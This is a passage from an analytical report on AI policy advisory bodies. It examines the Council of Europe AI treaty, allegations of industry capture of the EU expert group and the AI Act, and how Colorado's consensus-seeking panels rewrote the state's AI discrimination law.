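If the claims are even partly right, though, evidence can still reach a law when an advisory body is banned from making recommendations, but somebody else must turn it into a proposal. California had a working group with a freer mandate and a senator with a bill. The UN panel reports to a Dialogue that cannot legislate, so nobody has the job of turning its findings into a rule unless a national government takes them up.

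### The Council of Europe's move from study to treaty

The Council of Europe provides the best evidence that changing a committee's mandate changes what it produces. The organisation, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2019 its ministers set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The committee adopted a feasibility study in December 2020 and proposed possible elements of a framework a year later.

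The ministers then gave a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which started work in 2022, a mandate to negotiate a binding convention. Delegates from the 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended as observers. The ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, four years and eight months after the study began.

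The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and is open to countries outside Europe, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). It will bind states directly and companies only indirectly. Each state that ratifies it must make sure that its public authorities, and private firms acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state must also address the risks from other private firms' use of AI, but may do so either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other suitable measures. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. They must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, but need not impose one.

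Britain, the United States, the EU and seven others signed the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, as Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* reported. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), after the European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101. In mid-June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no ratification for Canada, Japan, Israel, Iceland and six other signatories. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. The convention was still not in force in June 2026, 25 months after its adoption.

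This case is an imperfect counter-example because the negotiators were government delegates, which made the second committee closer to a diplomatic conference than to a panel of independent experts. The ministers had given it a different task and filled it with people who could commit their governments to a text, at least provisionally. A group of professors with the same written mandate might have produced an equally good draft that no state had agreed to.

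### Whether the task or the sponsor's will decides

Setting the international bodies side by side shows how much the task determines what comes out.

| Body | Task | Product | What others still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-Level Advisory Body | Recommend ways to govern AI internationally | Report, September 2024 | Negotiate the terms of any new institution |
| Experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* | Summarise research without recommending policy | Reports in 2024 and 2025 | Choose a policy, draft it and enact it |
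| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence without prescribing policy | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Choose a policy, draft it and enact it |
| Council of Europe's ad hoc committee | Study whether a legal framework was feasible | Study, December 2020, and possible elements, December 2021 | Decide to negotiate |
| Council of Europe's Committee on AI | Negotiate a convention | Treaty text, May 2024 | Ratify it and adapt national law |

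A mandate to draft rules removes some of the steps between advice and obligation, but the draft still needs votes to pass, as the fate of the Brazilian jurists' bill showed. Similarly, the Council of Europe's negotiators finished a treaty that then had to wait for countries to ratify it.

A rough comparison of the sixteen bodies discussed earlier suggests that a mandate to advise on law makes little difference to whether a law follows. Seven had a mandate that covered new or changed rules for AI: the CDEI's board in Britain, the Australian, Japanese, Brazilian and Californian groups, and the two in Colorado. Two of the seven, Japan's and California's, pass the strict test, which requires a law in force that follows the body's advice. Colorado's work group should become the third in January. Of the other nine bodies, two pass, the EU's expert group and the NSCAI.

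But this classification is disputable. The European Commission asked its group for policy recommendations as well as ethics guidelines, so the group could be counted with the seven. The rates would then be three out of eight and one out of eight, which looks like a real advantage for legal mandates. Because one doubtful label makes that much difference, the sample cannot settle the question.

A larger sample would not separate the mandate's effect from the sponsor's intent, because a sponsor that intends to legislate also writes the mandate, as in the four cases closest to binding law. Tama's finding that narrow mandates are associated with greater impact has the same problem, because a sponsor may set a narrow question when it already knows what it is willing to change.

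The most useful cases are those where the sponsor's willingness to make binding rules changed after it wrote the mandate. Australia's government dropped the guardrails under a new minister, although the expert group had done what its mandate required. Brazil's two chambers treated the same draft differently. California's working group endorsed no bill, but its advice reached a statute because a senator and the governor were ready for one. In all three, the outcome matched what politicians wanted more closely than what they had asked their experts to do.

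The mandate still has some effect of its own. If a body has finished a draft, later politicians can use it when political support returns, even if ministers had lost interest. The Framework Convention is open to governments that had no part in commissioning it.

A mandate also determines which proposals a sponsor can be made to refuse. When the Australian government abandoned a published proposal for ten guardrails, journalists and opposition politicians could ask why. The Geneva panel proposed no rules, so no government had to reject any. Even a duty like the American one, to explain inaction on a committee's recommendations, would have applied to almost nothing.

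## Did industry capture the advice?

The European Commission chose the members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI and decided what the group would write. When it set up the group in June 2018, it gave about half the seats to companies and their trade associations. Ten months later the group published ethics guidelines that named no forbidden uses of AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, said industry representatives had forced the idea of forbidden uses out of the text. This is the best-documented accusation of capture among the sixteen bodies compared earlier.

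### What would count as evidence

Some scholars define regulatory capture so broadly that it covers any effect of special interests on what governments do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one such definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which a patients' group that wins a change to a medicines law has captured the law. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a narrower and more useful definition, which also requires the rules to move away from the public interest.

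*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. Officials who know less than the companies they regulate will ask those companies for help, even though the companies have a stake in the answer. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI.

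Four kinds of evidence are relevant: who sits on the body, who pays them, what changed between drafts, and whether the final law is weaker as a result. Seats and funding show only that industry had an opportunity to influence the advice. A changed draft can show influence, though the change may have been an improvement. A weaker law would matter most to the public but is the hardest effect to prove.

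### Who sat on the EU group and who paid them

The three counts of the membership differ slightly. One comes from slides Metzinger presented in March 2019, which the European Parliament published. The others come from two journalistic investigations, Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* and EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

| Count | Total | Business | Academics | Civil society | Public agencies |
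|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides | 52 | 23 companies | 19 | 10 | Not listed |
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26, including lobby associations | Not given | 10 | Not given |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |

Trade associations explain part of the difference. The ten civil society organisations on the slides probably include a few, since 26 business members, 19 academics and ten civil society groups would add up to 55, and the group had 52 members. EUobserver's higher total probably includes people who joined as replacements. Business held between 44% and 50% of the seats, depending on the count. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, complained of a business majority, a slight exaggeration.

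Some interests were represented more than once. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to DigitalEurope, a trade association that also had a seat. The group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was on SAP's supervisory board. By contrast, the group had only four ethicists and no academic expert on data protection, according to Klöver and Fanta. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after an affiliated union gave up its own.

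Internal documents obtained by EUobserver show that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer company representatives, which means officials shifted the balance towards business before the group met. The Commission's spokesperson defended the final membership, citing its range of expertise and its balance of gender and geography.

EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives worked for institutions with funding from large technology companies. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi ran a laboratory funded by Google and Microsoft, and declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper published while he was in the group. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said his funders had no influence on his work, and Renda said Google had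 played no part in choosing him. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot check what they disclosed.

However, funding is a poor guide to what these members wanted. Access Now also took money from technology companies, yet it campaigned for red lines and criticised industry's weight in the group. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money need not change anyone's opinion. He thinks the effect comes from selection, because academics critical of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it funds. Its supporters therefore end up overrepresented among the experts available to governments.

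### How the red lines disappeared

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to identify uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and settled on several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automated identification through facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. A leaked draft had a "Red Lines" section listing applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*.

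Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä then instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the term stayed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure that "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them.

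The wording had already changed from "red lines" to "critical concerns" when the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* was made public on 18 December 2018. The concerns listed were identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and possible longer-term risks. According to a note at the top, the members had not agreed on how serious these were. Microsoft, which had no seat of its own but belonged to DigitalEurope, publicly welcomed the choice of "concerns" over "red lines", according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*.

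The final version of 8 April 2019, which followed more than 500 comments, did not restore the red lines. The nearest equivalent is a general clause that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged this on his slides, but a company that applies the clause to its own product will rarely conclude that it must stop.

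The documents confirm that the group deleted the term, but not who insisted on the deletion. The main witnesses on that point are Metzinger and Pachl, who both lost the argument. Their accounts agree, and Microsoft's comment shows which wording one large company preferred. *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) reports that Bonefeld-Dahl maintained the group's work was balanced and did not lean towards industry. She did not address the alleged ultimatum there.

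Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the fullest defence of the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She points out that the group adopted documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its view, and that any member could have published a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, including Metzinger and Pachl. She also writes that members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society on the most controversial points, such as a principle that AI should do good and the possible risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. She does not mention the red lines.

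The dispute over AGI supports her. Metzinger wanted to keep the section on long-term risks, which the group debated until the last hour of its last meeting. According to Klöver and Fanta, the strongest opponents were two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, who threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The section was cut to a footnote saying that many members thought such scenarios unrealistic. So industry can't be blamed for weakening this passage, which matters a good deal to people worried about the most capable models.

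On balance, industry members very probably had the red lines removed from the guidelines. That meets the third test, a change between drafts.

### Ethics washing

Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", which he defined on his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He accused both governments and companies of it. But he also described the guidelines as "the best in the world on the subject", in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

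Smuha replies that the criticism was aimed at the wrong people, since the Commission had explicitly asked for voluntary guidelines. After commenters complained that the December draft blurred the line between ethics and law, the group appointed a small legal task force. The final text separates the duty to obey the law from the ethical principles and states that the guidelines do not substitute for regulation.

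Some scholars see a subtler kind of capture in the guidelines' wording. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue that the term "trustworthy AI" was open-ended enough for lawyers, ethicists and companies each to see their own aims in it, while the text favoured industry's demands over ethics. Their evidence, a close reading of the guidelines and the later policy recommendations, can show whose concerns the wording favours, but not how the wording came about or how it affected companies.

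If industry used the ethics debate to cause a delay, the delay was short. The group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because members feared that the guidelines would be late, and Klöver and Fanta thought this suited DigitalEurope. But the group resumed the discussion and published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines.

### What the group asked for in June 2019

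The second report contains 33 recommendations on policy and investment, some of them with several parts. Many concern research funding, skills, use of AI in the public sector, and a single European market for trustworthy AI. The section on regulation goes much further than the guidelines:

- Governments should ban AI-enabled scoring of individuals on a mass scale, and refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance.
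- The EU should sort AI systems into risk classes, with rules in proportion to the risk, as IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* describes.
- For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, the EU should consider mandatory traceability and auditability, and checks before use.
- Officials should map the existing laws that apply to AI and explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in the guidelines.

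The group that refused to print "red lines" in April called for a scoring ban in June, with the same chair and the same industry members. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations, which may explain why the text contains something for each side. Pachl still called the regulatory part "watered-down", and Metzinger and Access Now's Fanny Hidvegi publicly condemned the report, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now objected that the report's main aim was to spread AI as quickly as possible, but welcomed its call for a scoring ban and for criteria for red lines.

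A group captured by industry would hardly have asked for a ban and mandatory checks. The documents may differ because they had different audiences. Companies were supposed to apply the guidelines themselves, so a list of prohibitions there would have put their reputations at stake immediately. The recommendations asked governments to act later, and companies could still lobby against whatever the Commission proposed.

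### From the group's advice to the AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised in 2019 to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days, but in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper for consultation instead. It proposed mandatory checks for high-risk AI but no list of banned uses. Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background, that officials had written the White Paper without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results, and that members had read about it in the press. They described the ethicists in the group as a "fig leaf".

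The European Commission, by contrast, lists the White Paper among the initiatives that drew on the group's recommendations. Both accounts can be true, since officials could have used the published reports without consulting the group. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh themselves considered the checks before sale the strongest proposal in the White Paper, and the group had recommended something similar eight months earlier.

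The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, nine months after the group's mandate ended. Most of the group's main ideas appear there in some form.

| Subject | What the group wrote | Commission's proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | A "critical concern" in April 2019; a ban on mass scoring recommended in June | Ban on social scoring by public authorities | Ban that also covers companies |
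| Biometric identification | A critical concern; stronger limits recommended | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Similar ban with exceptions, plus bans on some other biometric uses |
| Covert AI | A critical concern | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | The same duty |
| Safety, data quality, human oversight, traceability | Voluntary requirements, then a recommendation to consider binding ones | Duties for high-risk systems | Duties for high-risk systems |
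| Social and environmental wellbeing | One of seven requirements | Voluntary codes | Voluntary codes |
| Autonomous weapons | A critical concern | Outside the law's scope | Outside the law's scope |
| Long-term risks of very capable AI | A footnote | Nothing specific | Duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks |

The Commission proposed the first four bans in 2021. They covered social scoring, live biometric identification, AI that manipulates people subliminally, and AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of groups such as children. The European Parliament then pressed for more, and the final Act also forbids untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools with narrow exceptions, and predictions of crime based only on profiling. Companies that use a banned practice risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

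Two of the uses on Metzinger's original list, citizen scoring and facial identification, thus became at least partly illegal. A third, covert AI, had to be disclosed. The group does not deserve all the credit, since the Commission consulted widely in 2020 and campaigners had called for red lines since the guidelines appeared. But the group was on record asking for a scoring ban almost two years before the proposal.

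Deleting the red lines from the guidelines therefore did not keep prohibitions out of the law. It may have narrowed or delayed them, but there is no direct evidence that it did either, so the fourth test, that the law ended up weaker, is not met here.

### Did lawyers or lobbyists remove the rest?

Another explanation for the missing advice may be that some of it could not be turned into law. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the final Act. Clusters of similar opinions cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Claims phrased as concrete duties, oversight arrangements or administrative tasks matched the final law more often than broad claims about values or strategy. Lake concludes that the legal process filters out what officials cannot enforce, and prefers this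 explanation to lobbying capture.

The fate of the group's seven requirements fits this well. EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of them, and quotes a footnote in which officials called environmental and social wellbeing "too vague for a legal act". A court would indeed struggle to decide whether a recruitment program had served society's wellbeing, while it can check whether a company kept logs. (The group had listed social and environmental wellbeing as one requirement, so the footnote accounts for only one of the two that EUobserver counts as missing.)

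Legal filtering does not explain why the group removed the red lines. A ban on scoring citizens is easier to enforce than most of what the group kept, and the group was writing a voluntary document, not legislation. Lake's method also measures only how closely submissions match the law. If companies persuaded officials to drop a demand as unworkable, the result would look like neutral filtering. Companies can afford lawyers who turn their demands into precise amendments, so a filter that favours precise wording may favour companies too.

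The red lines were probably removed from the guidelines because of pressure from members, while social and environmental wellbeing probably dropped out of the duties because it was difficult to draft as one.

### Influence outside the expert group

Industry had other routes to the law, and several seem to have mattered more than its seats in the group. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) that large technology companies pressed the Commission during the early drafting to let providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. The final Act allows this for most such systems. The Commission's stated reason was that few people yet knew how to audit AI. That is plausible, but the companies had also asked for this result, so it is stronger evidence of a weakened law than anything in the guidelines.

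In 2023 the lobbying moved to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, used internal documents and lobbying records to show that technology companies had disproportionate access to senior officials. Its conclusion in November that they had largely prevented duties on these models was premature. In December negotiators agreed on binding rules that required documentation for general-purpose models, and testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for the most powerful ones. OpenAI had publicly favoured regulation while lobbying to weaken the Act, according to Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*.

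Industry took different positions on AI regulation. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) notes that ten companies and other organisations in Europe and the United States had expressed support for laws on high-risk AI, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association, warned that amendments made in 2023 could be disastrous for the European economy.

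The largest concession came after the Act was in force. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Businesses complained that overlapping rules made it hard to compete with American and Asian rivals, and the Commission proposed to simplify its digital laws. Talks between Parliament and governments broke down in April 2026, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. The negotiators then reached a deal that weakened and delayed the rules, and critics called this caving in to Big Tech, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Council & Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, so lobbying was not the only reason for the delay.

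The deal postponed the duties that the Commission had derived from the expert group's guidelines. The Act also includes prohibitions, which the guidelines did not, and these have applied since February 2025. Industry's pressure on the group seems to have had little lasting effect, but its later pressure on legislators helped delay the part of the group's advice that had become law.

Research on capture in AI policy also points to channels of industry influence other than advisory panels. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel, 13 named direct advocacy, and ten named influence over academics. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, missing rules, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. The study collected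 informed opinions and did not measure how laws changed.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the risk of capture as one reason to avoid a central AI regulator, since the leading companies could gain power over it. But legislators are open to the same pressure when there is no regulator, as California's were when they dropped the audit duty from SB 53.

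### Why governments want companies in the room

The argument for including industry members is that they have knowledge outsiders lack. The Commission wanted guidelines that developers could apply, and Smuha argues that this required people who built and used AI systems in different sectors. Klöver and Fanta, who were critical of the group, found its guidelines far more concrete than earlier voluntary codes, with an assessment list and detailed questions for developers. Some of that detail probably came from practitioners. Bergmann, who worked on the red lines with Metzinger, was himself a company employee.

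Members could also resist industry influence. When Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the text, the other members refused, according to EUobserver. The group also declined to use Google Docs for its drafts.

*Beware of Big Tech Steering AI Regulation* (Kirchschläger, 2024) compares inviting technology companies to help write AI rules to inviting drug cartels to help plan the fight against trafficking. The comparison assumes that governments want to abolish the industry, but nearly all of them want AI companies to operate under rules. Governments need to learn what companies know without letting them decide the rules. A company with a seat in a group that works by consensus both provides information and helps draft the rules. Officials could instead hear company engineers as witnesses and leave the drafting to members with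 no stake in the outcome.

### The AI Act's Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act creates an Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, where member states sit. The forum's membership must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small businesses with large ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission appointed 174 members on 1 June 2026 from more than 700 applicants. Five organisations, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three standards bodies, have permanent seats. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once.

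The criticism has hardly changed since 2019. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has an employee in the Forum, counts 36 members from registered non-profit organisations in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). That is 21%, close to the 19% that Metzinger's slides gave for civil society in the expert group. ECNL fears that the Forum could become another lobbying channel for business. But many of the other 138 members are from universities, according to Dantas in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, which describes one of the Forum's meetings. The law can count these members as non-commercial, so the figure of 36 cannot show whether the Commission has met the balance rule.

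ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the Forum's members. Meanwhile, officials were preparing guidance on the Act's prohibitions and high-risk categories, and legislators were negotiating the delay to the high-risk rules, without formal advice from the Forum. According to Dantas, the Forum later discussed draft guidelines on high-risk systems. In July it still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs.

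The Commission's AI Office sets the Forum's agenda and runs its meetings, and the Forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. Officials therefore keep much of the control they had over the earlier expert group. But the Act says the Commission must consult the Forum, among others, when it requests technical standards or drafts common specifications to use in their place. These documents detail what a high-risk system must do, so the balance of the Forum's members will matter most when it is consulted on them.

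## Does the need for consensus prevent binding rules?

According to Metzinger, industry members of the EU's expert group threatened to leave. They had leverage because the group worked by consensus, so the other members could not simply outvote them. Many advisory bodies also work by consensus, either under a formal rule or out of a habit of recommending only what all or nearly all members accept.

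Critics argue that consensus weakens advice, because the most reluctant member decides how strong it can be. Suppose five experts would accept rules of strictness up to 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale of ten rather than have no rule. The strictest rule they could all accept is 2, while a majority would accept 5. Defenders reply that the weaker rule may become law and the stricter one may not, because a legislator makes few enemies by adopting a text that companies and consumer groups have both accepted.

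The critics' argument depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the result is no law, whoever wants the least regulation can hold out. But if a strict law will take effect anyway, companies need a deal, and the law's supporters can hold out. Colorado is a useful test because two panels worked on the same strict law, which would take effect unless legislators changed it.

### Colorado's first panel

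Governor Jared Polis signed the law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that make or heavily influence decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, schooling, insurance and health care. Developers of these systems and the organisations using them, which the law called deployers, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact and run a risk-management programme. Technology companies objected, and Polis almost immediately signed a letter promising to revise the law. Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, signed it too, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

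The legislature's AI Impact Task Force had the job of proposing changes. Rodriguez chaired the 26-member group, which included three other legislators, trade association staff, academics and consumer advocates. They met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. According to the task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), they spent the first meeting on procedure, heard presentations at the next four and discussed recommendations only at the last.

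The February 2025 report sorted the proposed changes by how far members agreed. Members apparently agreed on a few minor changes, which the report did not list. They thought they could agree on others, such as the timing of impact assessments, and that a third set depended on bargains across several parts of the law. They firmly disagreed on seven subjects, including the duty of care, and made no substantive recommendation on them. They asked policymakers and interest groups to keep talking.

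Members of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force moved further apart at the end of their work. A draft of their *Final Recommendations* (2025), dated the day before their last meeting, listed five firm disagreements. The final version added trade secrets and the attorney general's rule-making powers, which the draft had placed among the subjects where agreement was achievable.

Rodriguez introduced an amending bill on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the session ended, and it died on the last day, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025). Legislators adjourned without amending or delaying the law, as KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported. They tried again in a special session in August and announced a deal, but lobbyists defeated it within half a day, according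 to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). The only change the special session made was to move the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

### Colorado's second panel

In October 2025 Polis appointed the Colorado AI Policy Work Group and changed most of the process. According to The Gazette, the group had 19 voting members, two non-voting members and a professional facilitator, but no legislators or lobbyists. The first panel had only five members. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) counted 18 members from three blocs: AI developers, organisations that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed a similar format in August.

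The group met in private for five months. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist, and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project acted as go-betweens for business and consumer groups. Burrows told The Gazette that liability and enforcement had taken hundreds of hours (*Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*, 2026). On 17 March 2026 Polis announced unanimous agreement on a draft text.

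The agreement was less solid than it sounded. Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member also voted for "targeted revisions", meaning they wanted changes that other members might reject. The group had repeatedly put off its final vote because of late disputes, such as whether to exempt hospitals and insurers. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law and former vice chair of the first panel, told Colorado Public Radio that the yes votes came with "many caveats" (*AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026).

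The text still became law within two months. Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced it as Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) found the bill "virtually identical" to the group's draft, except that the draft gave companies up to 90 days to correct an alleged violation, while the bill cut that to 60 days and ended the right in 2030.

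Fear that changes would break the agreement protected the text, and members repeatedly asked legislators to leave it alone. According to the Miami Herald, Rodriguez privately tried to restore impact assessments but gave up because he risked losing the deal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that Consumer Reports and two union bodies asked for amendments at the Senate hearing. Loren Furman, the president of the Chamber of Commerce, who had sat on both panels, also asked for amendments there.

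### What the agreement removed and kept

The four columns below follow the main provisions from the 2024 law to its replacement.

| Subject | 2024 law | First panel, February 2025 | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care | Firm disagreement | Removed; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments | Required every year | Agreement on timing achievable | Removed |
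| Risk-management programme | Required | Depended on other changes | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Depended on other changes | Removed |
| Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in a decision | Firm disagreement | Those that "materially influence" a decision |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Not among its examples | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
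| Challenging a decision | Right to appeal | Firm disagreement | Human review, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Time to correct a violation | None | Firm disagreement | 60 days, until 2030 |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also requires a deployer to explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and to let the person correct wrong data. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses and known limits. The act divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault, which settled the dispute that had blocked the special session's bills. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the act, as under the 2024 law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

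The fate of impact assessments supports the critics of consensus. Members of the first panel thought they could agree on when companies should do these assessments, but the second panel unanimously abolished them. The surviving duties mostly require companies to tell people about a decision, not to check beforehand whether a system discriminates. Dennis Dougherty, head of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, told legislators the bill might be "the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

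The consumer groups probably doubted that the strict 2024 law would ever take effect, so it gave them little to bargain with. It was due to start in June if nobody agreed, but legislators had already postponed it once, Polis wanted it changed, and Furman had said before the talks that she would support another delay if they failed.

The critics also have to explain why three bills to amend the law failed in 2025, when legislators tried to change it without a broad agreement. Rodriguez was the leading sponsor throughout. The strongest evidence that consensus helped in Colorado is that his first attempt after the interest groups agreed passed in less than two weeks.

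### Other explanations for Colorado's agreement

Consensus was only one of many differences between the two attempts. For instance, the first panel reported a year before the law's start date and the second about three and a half months before it. But the special session failed with less than six months left, so a close deadline alone was not enough.

The federal government also put pressure on the state. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised Colorado's law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order came during the panel's talks, so it could have pushed members towards a weaker text. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. Both steps came after the March agreement, so they could have affected only the legislature.

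In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) write that the state replaced the law "likely in response" to industry opposition, the executive order and the lawsuit. Rodriguez similarly said that his new bill reflected the Trump administration's approach to AI, and complained of the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying. The bill passed quickly even though the lawsuit may have reduced the pressure on legislators. On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement of the old law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

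The composition of the panel and its private meetings may matter more. Members could offer concessions without their supporters or opponents watching, and no legislator had a position to defend. But Polis, who favoured a moratorium on state AI laws, chose the members, and a sponsor can make agreement easier by leaving out the people least likely to agree. The two sides had also been arguing for nearly two years by then and knew each other's limits, an advantage that no sponsor could have given the first panel.

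The two panels show that a body seeking consensus can produce binding rules. They differed in too many ways to show which difference produced the agreement, or whether a majority vote would have produced a stronger law. The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but in July the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the weaker act, according to Arnold & Porter.

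### Unanimity and the US fiscal commission

More than two-thirds of the national security commissions that Tama studied issued unanimous reports. According to Tama, this is because members spend dozens of hours together in private, many are retired politicians with no career to protect, and they know that a split would reduce their influence. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the 9/11 Commission, said that satisfaction and respect for one another led him and others to decide against writing minority opinions.

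If most panels agree but only some change policy, unanimity cannot be the main reason some succeed. Tama himself says unanimity is not enough without the right political conditions. In 2006 the five Republicans and five Democrats on the Iraq Study Group agreed on a strategy for the war, but President Bush rejected their main proposals. Barack Obama, then a senator, adopted them and later used them as president.

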